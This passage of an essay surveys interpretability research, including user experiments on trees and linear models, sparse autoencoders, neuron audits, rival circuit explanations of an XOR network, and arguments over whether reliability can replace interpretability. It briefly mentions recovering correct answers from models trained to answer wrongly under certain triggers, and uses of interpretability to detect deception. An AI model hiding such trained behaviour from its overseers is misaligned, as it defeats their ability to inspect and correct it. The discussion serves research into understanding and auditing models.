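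Small differences in size seem to matter less. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between trees of depth 2 and depth 3, or between linear models with three and six weights. Large differences presumably still matter, since a tree with 5,000 questions should be harder to follow than one with five. Some older studies found that people sometimes understood larger models better, perhaps because the smaller ones conflicted with what people already knew.

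Rawshan and colleagues also built a computer model of the people in their experiment, which comes closer to a common principle. The program simulates forgetting what was read, and chooses a strategy by weighing the chance of a right answer against the time it takes. After the researchers fitted three settings to each participant, the program's accuracy at predicting answers had a correlation of 0.91 with people's across 12 combinations of data, explanation and test. For reversing answers, the correlation was 0.72.

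This favors monism, since one trade-off governs the choice of strategy for both trees and weights. But the match is partly a result of fitting to the same people's answers, and Rawshan and colleagues had to program the strategies for trees and for weights separately. The trade-off explains why a person chooses one available strategy over another, but not why different strategies are available for trees and linear models.

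### Does following a model lead to better decisions?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either eight inputs or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw its weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on the apartments in the main comparisons, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

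In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Within this one class, then, seeing the weights made a model easier to predict only when the model was small.

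The people who guessed best followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the hidden model with eight inputs, although on average everyone would have done better by simply accepting them.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices at a tenth of the originals, gave the same result.

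The difference seems to be caused by presentation. When people in the third experiment estimated every price before seeing the model, those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They add that weights can help people find a model's mistakes in advance, since they used the large weight on bathrooms to design the unusual apartment.

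A person can therefore simulate a model well without making good decisions with it, or the reverse. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) likewise treats forward simulation as a test of the ability to predict, which is only one of the abilities that make up understanding. Studies of decisions made with AI instead measure how far people rely on it, or how well the person and the AI do together. This difference supports pluralism about purposes, but it does not support Räz's claim about model classes, because every model in the apartment experiments was linear.

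### Experts and what they see

Most of these participants were members of the public recruited online. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists instead. They watched 11 at work and surveyed 197 more. Each participant used either an additive model with its plots or a set of boosted trees with SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs. The two models were almost equally accurate at predicting who earned more than $50,000 from 1994 American census data.

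Kaur and colleagues planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age. Only four of the 11 data scientists showed any suspicion about this. One who saw the jump in the additive model's plot commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, the 11 noticed 2.5 of six common problems, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

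In the survey, people with additive models read the plots more accurately and with less mental effort than people with SHAP. This favours additive models, although the comparison varied both the model and the tool for displaying it. Reading the plots correctly also did not guarantee good judgement, and about two-thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use.

Kaur and colleagues also showed some participants nonsensical explanations, rearranging the names of the inputs so that the least important appeared the most important. This made people less confident in the model but no less willing to use it. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve models with such explanations, though experience did not remove the problem.

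Professional background also affects which form people like. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) predicted loan defaults and online fraud with equations that multiply inputs raised to various powers. They rewrote each equation as a rule in words, a scorecard with points, and a simple count of warning signs, then showed all four forms to 36 people. For every form, 92–100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. People rated all three rewritten forms easier than the equation.

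| Preferred form | Finance and risk professionals (14) | AI researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in words | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or count | 29% | 72% |
| Equation | 14% | 10% |

This is a small exploratory study of what people said they would use. Rewriting an equation in another form also changed its predictions. For loans, the shortened equation scored 0.885 on picking out defaulters, the rule in words 0.642 and the scorecard 0.329. Random guessing would score about 0.10. Participants had no information about accuracy, so they may have preferred forms they would have rejected if they had known how much accuracy was lost.

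The rule in words also shows that a comprehension question may test very little. The rule predicts default when, for example, total interest received is high and the last payment is low, but it doesn't define "high" or "low". A reader can easily tell which way each input moves the prediction, but can't work out the prediction for a particular borrower. This reader would do well by de Regt's criterion, which requires only qualitative consequences, and badly on forward simulation.

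Differences between tests may explain many of the conflicts between studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that Rong and colleagues surveyed user studies, found inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance, and attributed these mainly to differences in method. Many of the medical studies listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) measure understanding by asking people whether they understood. Fewer test that understanding, for instance by comparing how important people think each input is with how important it is to the model. The confidence of Kaur's data scientists is a good reason to prefer the second method.

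### Separating the function from its form

In nearly all of these tests, people answer questions about single cases, so the results measure local understanding, while Räz is interested in how well people grasp the whole function. The comparisons of trees and linear models also change two things at once, because the models differ in both the functions they compute and how they look.

Researchers could separate the effect of notation from that of the kind of function by testing people on two small functions. One could be the example tree, 100 + 50*A* + 70*AB*, which contains an interaction, and the other the additive function 100 + 50*A* + 30*B*. As before, *A* and *B* indicate whether *a* is over 40 and *b* is over 2. Each function can be written as a short equation or as a tree with at most two questions on any path. One group would see both functions as equations and another would see both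 as trees, and everyone would describe from memory how each function treats every case. If the equation worked better for the additive function and the tree worked better for the other, the functions would favour different routes, as Räz's account implies. If the same form worked better for both, notation would matter more than the kind of function.

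## Do neural networks also need several methods of interpretation?

The people in these experiments could see each whole model on a page. Nobody can read a large neural network that way, so researchers study it with tools. For example, they search for inputs that strongly activate one part of it, switch parts off, or train a second network to translate the activity of the first. If people need different means to understand a linear model and a tree, one might expect different kinds of network to need different tools. The evidence for that is mixed, but there is better evidence that several methods, and even incompatible explanations, apply to the same network.

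### Moving methods between architectures

Image networks such as InceptionV1, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, take the brightness of pixels as input. Researchers can find out what a unit in the network responds to with feature visualisation, which Mordvintsev and colleagues used. This method starts from random noise and repeatedly changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the unit's activity. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of InceptionV1 units that respond to curves and together cover every orientation. Edges and angles excite them weakly, as one would expect of curve detectors, and the researchers found no sign that the units had a second, unrelated function.

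OpenAI researchers, with colleagues at Google, later extended the method to combinations of units. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, the pictures showed that one network distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the noodles around them. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time, so the pictures had revealed something true about the network.

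Feature visualisation relies on small changes to the input, such as making a pixel slightly brighter. Words can't be changed gradually in this way, so the method doesn't carry over easily to language. Instead, researchers who study language models mostly look for existing passages that activate a unit.

Most language models are transformers, which have parts that InceptionV1 lacks. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of ordinary units, usually called neurons, which processes each position separately. Circuit analysis is the search for the heads and neurons that carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They ran the network on such sentences and on versions with other names, copied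 the activity of chosen heads from one run into the other, and checked whether the prediction changed. In the circuit they found, some heads pick out the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and the last group copies the remaining name, Mary.

Recurrent networks read a text one word at a time, carrying forward a fixed-size summary called the state, and have no attention heads. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods from transformer research on two modern recurrent networks, RWKV and the state-space model Mamba. One method steers a model by adding to its internal activity the average difference between two kinds of text, such as polite and rude replies. Another reads a provisional next-word prediction out of each layer. A third tries to recover the right answer from inside models trained to give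 wrong ones under certain conditions. Most of this worked, and using the state improved some of the methods.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because all three methods treat a layer's activity as a list of numbers and hardly depend on how the network produced the list. Wang and colleagues' explanation depends heavily on this, since it describes a division of labour among attention heads.

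Methods have also moved from language to images. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders, a tool better known from work on language models, to the early layers of InceptionV1. This revealed curve detectors that the study of single units had missed.

Even one transformer can need several tools. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tried to replace the workings of GPT-2 with readable parts and needed three designs of translator. One handles the part of attention that determines which earlier words matter, another the part that determines what to copy from them, and the third the block of neurons. The design for the neurons doesn't work for attention, because attention mixes information from different positions. So a method's limits depend on the kind of part it was built for, and one network can contain several kinds. This gives some support to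 pluralism about means, but it doesn't show that each class of network needs its own method.

### Neurons or features?

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to seemingly unrelated inputs polysemantic, and they found so many that Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, each of which could represent a concept. But if a cat is sitting on a chair, all three neurons fire,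 so the pattern for bread appears too. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder relies on this to undo the packing. It is a second network that turns the activity of one layer into a much longer list of features *f*₁, *f*₂, … and then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. Each feature contributes a fixed pattern of neuron activity, such as "neurons 1 and 2". In a common version, no feature can be negative and training minimises

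(error in rebuilding the activity) + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The second term pushes most features to zero, much as Rudin's penalty removes rules from a list. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and name it. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude. When researchers boosted it, Claude brought up the bridge in its answers even when it was irrelevant.

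The company then traced how features affect one another to find circuits made of features. In one test, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for the next line. Claude's line ended in "rabbit", and features for words that rhyme with "grab it" were active inside the model before it began that line.

A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features it has, and a larger number divides concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Astral Codex Ten reports that by 2025 different teams had produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature which seemed to mean God might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Using a sparse autoencoder also commits the researcher in advance to the theory that features are rarely active and add up linearly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy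 of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The assumption about adding up can fail. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a network that had learned the position of a car. When researchers moved the network's activity in a straight line from the pattern for one position to the pattern for another, the output became garbled along the way, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. The patterns seem to lie along something more complicated than a straight line.

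### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped introduce the theory of superposition, argued that the neurons had been readable after all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) blames the earlier difficulty in reading them on poor tools and design faults in the early networks. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 are easy to interpret, but 99–100% are in versions that have the same size and training data and later improvements to the architecture. Cats and cars both have a V-shaped outline, which would explain why one neuron responds to both. V-shaped flames and fox faces also excite it, and rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*.

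For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the audit counts each direction as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with today's AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The increase is still very large, although the old and new audits also used different criteria.

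The weak point is the criteria for deciding whether a neuron has a single meaning. One neuron began by responding to "iy", then also responded to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata considers this one concept that has branched out. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The disagreement can't be settled without a rule for counting concepts, and Cammarata accepts that the percentage of single-meaning neurons depends on where one sets the thresholds.

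*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids the problem by classifying neurons according to what they do in the network. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each word. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a small share of strong activations. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was easy because the alternative was random text, which seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, a word-by-word imitation of the neuron in its strongly active range repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues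 add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic show why earlier researchers may have given up too soon. They look at what a neuron adds to the network's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Those passages alone seem to mix computing with the Bible, and an automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

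A description of what a neuron adds also depends partly on the tool used to read it. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons control one grammatical behaviour.

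All this applies only to the blocks of neurons, and attention has to be studied with other methods. Knowing each neuron's main job also doesn't show what the neurons do together. Nanda gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires along with a representation of socks. The problem is again one of interactions. A list of what each neuron stands for leaves them out, just as a list of the questions in a decision tree leaves out the branches that connect them.

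### Changing the network, or putting it into words

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead of the tool. They trained language models much like GPT-2 but forced the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of thousands (OpenAI, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*). One circuit they found completes strings in Python code, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened them. The network stores the type of the opening mark, and attention then copies it to the end of the string. This is close to Rudin's approach, because the training enforces sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability. But the result explains only the sparse network, not the dense ones that people already use.

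Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic changed the form of the explanation rather than the network. Neuronpedia (2026), a platform for interpretability tools, describes their natural language autoencoders as a way to translate a model's internal thoughts into text. A sparse autoencoder produces features that somebody still has to name, whereas a natural language autoencoder produces readable text. That text can be plausible and wrong, like the game explanations by Krening and colleagues that matched what human players had said. The autoencoder has to rebuild its input from the text, which gives some protection because the rebuilding would fail if the text left out too much. Even so, the words might carry the information without meaning what a human reader takes them to mean.

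### How many explanations fit one small network?

A mechanistic explanation names an algorithm and locates its steps in the network. The light with two switches shows how both parts can go wrong. Suppose a network has two hidden units, *P* = *A* + *B* and *Q* = max(0, 3*A* + 3*B* − 2), and turns on the light when 2*P* − *Q* is more than one half.

| *A* | *B* | *P* | *Q* | 2*P* − *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
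| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

One person may read *P* as "at least one switch is up", which is true when *P* is above 0.5, and *Q* as "both are up", which is true when *Q* is above 2. The light is on when *P*'s statement is true and *Q*'s is false. Another person may swap the meanings, reading *P* as "both" with a cutoff of 1.5 and *Q* as "at least one" with a cutoff of 0.5. The light is then on when *Q*'s statement is true and *P*'s is false. Both readings get all four rows right, but they disagree about what each unit does.

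Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with only two hidden layers of three units on the same function, XOR, so that they could try every possibility.

They began with circuits. They listed every sub-network, ran each one as if it were the whole network, and kept the 85 that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they went through the units layer by layer and listed every way to cut a unit's activity into 0 and 1 so that it matched a logic gate, as in the table. If a unit's values overlapped so that no cut worked, they dropped that reading. The circuits had about 536 readings each on average, and 45,543 in total.

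They then began with algorithms. They wrote down two logical formulas for XOR and searched the network for units that could carry out the steps of each. For a stricter test, they ran the network on two inputs, copied the activity that was supposed to represent one step from one run into the other, and checked that the output changed as the formula predicted. In the example, this would expose the swapped reading. With both switches down, *P* and *Q* are both 0. Copying in *P* = 1 from a run with one switch up makes the output 2, so the light goes on. The original reading predicts this, since "at least one" is now true and "both" is false. On the swapped reading, both statements are false, so the light should stay off. Yet in the trained network, 159 placements, including some for each formula, passed this test perfectly.

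Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more explanations. When they increased the layer width from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These totals overstate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by a single unnecessary connection are counted separately. Some of the conflict also comes from forcing every unit to mean yes or no. In the example, *P* counts the switches that are up, and both readings are crude versions of that count. In other ways the totals are too low, since the search left out steps spread over several units and, in the larger experiments, the denser circuits.

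The implications for large models are less clear. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations as the number of gates rose to about four, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to learn far more than that. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone, but that is also a single easy task. They accept that the problem may be absent from large models and ask for a demonstration. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large network, and finding even one of the smallest is computationally hard, so a researcher who has found a good explanation will seldom know whether another would have passed the same tests.

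### Accepting several explanations, or asking for better tests

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think that researchers should stop looking for the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists explain an animal through its organs, its cells or its molecules, and none of these levels is the real one. For example, the firing of a nerve cell is a single step in one mechanism, and is itself produced by another, the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues think the same is true of neural networks, and that the best way to divide one up depends on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They call this explanatory pluralism, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding.

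Pluralism deals well with feature splitting. If an autoencoder's short list of features has one for cars and a longer list has one for each kind of car, both lists can be right. Cammarata reports something similar without an autoencoder. A small image network has a neuron for cars, while a large one has neurons for particular kinds of car.

The comparison with organs and cells works less well for the XOR networks. Organs and cells are compatible because they belong to different levels, whereas Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the level and the purpose the same. Their rival explanations contradict one another about which unit does what. A pluralist could reply that several of them are true because the network performs the computation in several places at once. But that claim needs evidence about the network, because it doesn't follow from the variety of researchers' purposes.

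The other response is that the tests are too weak. Méloux and colleagues leave both options open. If people only want to predict and control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. If they want a single explanation, the tests have to be stricter. Choosing the simplest circuit would not be enough, because simplicity didn't single one out in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify whatever it leaves out. Compact proofs impose a similar requirement, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation omits.

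Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine parts of both responses in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who wants to nudge a model can work with a rougher account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's claim that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". But they also hold that evidence can refute an explanation, which must match the network's internal activity at each layer as well as its output. They call this explanatory faithfulness. They judge explanations against an ideal explanation in terms of the structures the network has learned, and they argue that there is only one such ideal.

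So they are pluralists about the explanations people need and monists about what makes an explanation true. These views are compatible, just as a street plan and a road atlas can both be accurate even though a map with the river on the wrong side of town is wrong at any scale. The claim of uniqueness is harder to accept. The network's full calculation matches itself perfectly, but nobody learns anything from it. Every useful explanation leaves something out, so two explanations may match the activity about equally well and still disagree, as the accounts of the switches did before the stricter test.

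In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) have a different complaint, that researchers divide up the work of explanation without combining the results. Researchers use one tool to highlight pixels and another to list the inputs that counted for one decision, but nobody learns how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook think people need to know this to judge the system's safety. They recommend the coordinated strategies of the life sciences, in which researchers use many methods on one system, combine the results, test hypotheses and revise the theory.

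This kind of pluralism uses several methods to support one account, much as in the case of the cat and car neuron. Photographs that excited the neuron suggested it had two unrelated functions. The hypothesis that it responds to a V shape explained both, and was then tested with flames and rounded shapes, a test it could have failed. None of these steps would have been convincing alone.

### Discovering the parts

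The parts of a linear model are the weights in its equation, and the parts of a decision tree are its questions, so nobody needs to discover them. Räz's pluralism is about how people understand models whose parts are already visible. If the same function is written as both a tree and an equation, a short calculation shows that they agree. In a neural network, people dispute what the parts are, and a proposed explanation is a hypothesis that may be false. If two methods give different answers about a network, one of them may have failed, whereas a difference between a tree and an equivalent equation never means that one is wrong.

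The 45,543 explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted also don't affect functional interpretability in the case they studied, because the light is on in the same cases under all of them. Someone who knows that it is on when the switches differ understands the whole predictor function and has no reason to choose among the explanations. Räz considers inner workings only where they help people grasp the function, and they don't help in this case.

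Language models might need several methods of interpretation. Nobody can state a language model's predictor function as a short rule, so people may be able to grasp much of it only through its parts, in which case the choice of parts matters. To show that networks need several methods in Räz's sense, researchers would have to find that different decompositions help people predict different aspects of the same network's behaviour.

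There is little evidence of that kind so far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons with other tools on practical tasks. Steering a model with neurons worked about as well as steering it with trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The choice of tool mattered more for detecting than for steering. But these tasks test how useful a tool is, and a person can steer a model with a neuron without being able to predict what the model will do next.

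## Is interpretability a goal in itself or only a means?

People who steer a language model, use one to detect harmful text, or ask for a readable loan model want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as repairing the model, trusting it, or catching it discriminating. In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that they should pursue those goals directly.

### Krishnan's two arguments

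One of Krishnan's arguments is that nobody has adequately explained the concept of interpretability. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper in *Against Interpretability*, writes that people call an AI system interpretable roughly when its users can understand it, but don't explain what it means to understand an algorithm. They also disagree about whether users should understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it or the reasons that justify it. So if a developer announces that a new technique makes a network interpretable, nobody can show that it does, because there is no adequate account of interpretability to compare it with. Lipton had complained that the word has several meanings, which one can fix by choosing a meaning. Krishnan's objection is harder to meet, since choosing doesn't help if nobody has explained any of the candidates.

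Krishnan thinks people often confuse causes with justifications. If you ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe how their neurons are firing, they have told you what caused the answer but given you no reason to accept it. Tracing a signal through an artificial network has the same defect. A doctor who asks why a network classifies a tumour as malignant wants to know what about the tumour supports that diagnosis.

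Räz's work partly answers Krishnan's objection, since an examiner can test whether someone grasps a predictor function. But someone who can predict every output of a loan model may not know whether its refusals are justified, so the objection still applies to anyone who wants interpretability to provide justification.

The other argument is about the ends that interpretability serves. According to Beisbart and Räz, Krishnan lists three things it can help with: justifying a model, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining human judgement with a model's output. Each can be described without mentioning interpretability, and each may be achievable in other ways, which developers will tend to overlook if they make interpretability the goal. Still, in a passage that Pedeferri quotes, Krishnan says that her paper makes no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

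The two arguments are in tension, because showing that people can reach some end without interpretability requires knowing what counts as interpretability. If a regulator runs a model on thousands of applications and studies the results, it has interpreted the model by Murdoch and colleagues' definition, which requires only that people extract relevant knowledge from a model. It probably hasn't by Räz's definition, which requires a grasp of the whole function. Krishnan's second argument depends on a narrow definition like Räz's.

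### Two checks on a lender

Discrimination is a good test of the argument about ends because one can look for it by comparing outcomes for different groups or by reading the formula.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands and subtracting 10 if they live in a certain district, then approves anyone who scores at least 30. It has 100 applicants born in the country and 100 born abroad. In both groups, inside and outside the district, 40% earn 20,000, 30% earn 30,000 and 30% earn 40,000. The groups differ only in where they live.

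| Applicants | Live outside the district | Of these, approved | Live in the district | Of these, approved | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the country | 80 | 48 | 20 | 6 | 54 |
| Born abroad | 20 | 12 | 80 | 24 | 36 |

Anyone with a list of decisions and birthplaces can find the gap between 54 and 36 without seeing the formula. The same method would work for a neural network with a billion parameters. But the list doesn't show what caused the gap. If the foreign-born applicants had earned less, a formula that used only income could have produced a similar gap.

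Someone who reads the formula sees the deduction for the district immediately and can work out that without it the lender would approve 60 applicants from each group. But the formula doesn't mention birthplace, so a reader who doesn't know who lives in the district could conclude that the lender treats everyone alike and miss the gap. If the law required only that lenders use formulas people can read, this lender would comply.

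The example so far supports Krishnan's view, but a second lender is a harder case for it. This lender ignores addresses and subtracts 10 from the score of anyone born abroad. In its town, foreign-born applicants happen to earn 10,000 more than the others at every point in the income distribution, so it approves 60% of each group. Yet an applicant earning 30,000 gets the loan if born in the country and not if born abroad. Anyone who reads the formula can see this immediately, but a comparison of approval rates would not reveal it.

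A more careful test would also catch the second lender. The tester submits each application twice, changing only the birthplace, and checks whether the decision changes. This test needs no formula either, but it covers only the applications that the tester tries. Suppose the lender penalised foreign birth only for self-employed applicants under 25, and one applicant in a thousand fitted that description. A test on 500 real applications would have about a 60% chance of including none of them. If the model were a short formula or a small tree, the tester could find the rule by reading it.

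The two checks also have different aims, equal approval rates and equal treatment of otherwise identical applicants. Neither can settle whether the first lender's deduction is justified, because that depends partly on whether people in the district repay less often, and the lender has repayment data only for the people it approved.

Krishnan is therefore right that a regulator who thinks only of interpretability will miss discrimination that a simple count would find. But the count can't replace reading a model that is short enough to read, because reading it gives a guarantee about every possible applicant that a sample of tests cannot give.

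### Is reliability enough in medicine?

A more ambitious substitute for interpretability, drawn from medicine, is evidence that a system works. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) calls this view reliabilism and traces it to the philosopher Alex John London (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and much of medicine is still like this. Evidence that aspirin relieved pain justified the prescription. London thinks people should judge diagnostic software in the same way, preferably by randomised trials, and should not hold it to a stricter standard than drugs. A plausible explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. In a passage quoted in *Putting explainable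 AI in context*, London warns that "patients suffer, resources are wasted" when people rank explanation above careful testing.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar view by a different argument. Suppose a program classifies skin cancers, and a second program produces a heat map or tree to describe how the first relates the size, shape and colour of a mole to its classification. The doctor needs some reason to believe that this description is correct. If the second program is opaque too, the doctor has the same problem with it as with the first. Durán and Jongsma would instead base trust on evidence from outside the algorithm. Grote lists the sources of this evidence as verification and validation, robustness checks, the record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

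The argument about the second program works well against post-hoc explanations, and Rudin had made a related complaint about models that imitate a black box. The argument is much weaker against a small decision tree that makes the diagnosis itself, because the doctor reads the model directly and there is no second program to doubt.

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that reliable results settle what a doctor should do. A doctor may be justified in believing a diagnosis and still have to decide, with the patient, whether treatment is worth its side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that belief and action are hard to separate in medicine. An opaque program's recommendation of chemotherapy may depend on a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for how many more months of life, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find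 out what that judgement was. The program's accuracy record wouldn't reveal it either, because the judgement isn't a prediction that could turn out right or wrong.

Véliz and colleagues also point out that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, an algorithm correctly learns to suspect severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still recommends surgery for people who don't need it. This is a weaker case for interpretability than it looks, because the remedy they propose is randomised trials, which London already wanted. Still, a doctor who could see that the model used the postcode would know that its advice depended on the factory, and would have a reason to recheck it when the factory closed. Without that knowledge, a hospital has to repeat its trials on a schedule and could miss important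 changes in between.

The aspirin comparison has other weak points. Aspirin works the same way every year, while developers may keep updating an algorithm on new data. People also tend to trust automated advice too much. Véliz and colleagues ask whether transparency might protect against this, but the apartment-price experiments give little support for the idea.

*From understanding to justifying* applies the same reliabilism to forensic evidence. It sorts the grounds for trust into types of "reliability indicator", such as methods, standards and good practices in design and maintenance. It allows for occasional errors as long as the algorithm keeps producing scientifically valid results. Such errors are easier to accept in a screening programme, which can follow up doubtful cases, than in a criminal trial, where the court has to decide whether one particular result is right.

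### Grote's conditional defence of simple models

Grote agrees with Krishnan that interpretability is a means, so opacity is a problem only when it gets in the way of some purpose. Grote finds two such purposes in clinical medicine: a model should keep working outside the setting where it was trained, and doctors should make better decisions with it than without it. Grote disagrees with London about whether trials can ensure both.

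Drug trials are useful partly because their results often carry over to other patients. Grote argues that the results of software trials carry over much less well, since a model that works in one hospital can fail in another in the same city. One program for detecting a diabetic eye disease beat specialists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade. Researchers who examined several networks for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays found that many relied on text printed on the images, the edges of the picture or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a network can score very well and still fail on X-rays from a hospital that prints its labels differently.

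Knowing what a model relies on would help developers find such faults. Grote adds that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model that generalises. Developers could in principle train a model on data varied enough to cover every case it will be used on, though in medicine privacy rules and small datasets usually prevent this.

Knowing what a model relies on also affects decisions about individual patients. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque program can't tell whether it has detected something the doctor missed or made a mistake. Grote objects that saliency maps, a common remedy, show doctors where to look but not what to see. In one well-known check, several kinds of saliency map looked much the same when researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so those maps can't have shown what the network had learned.

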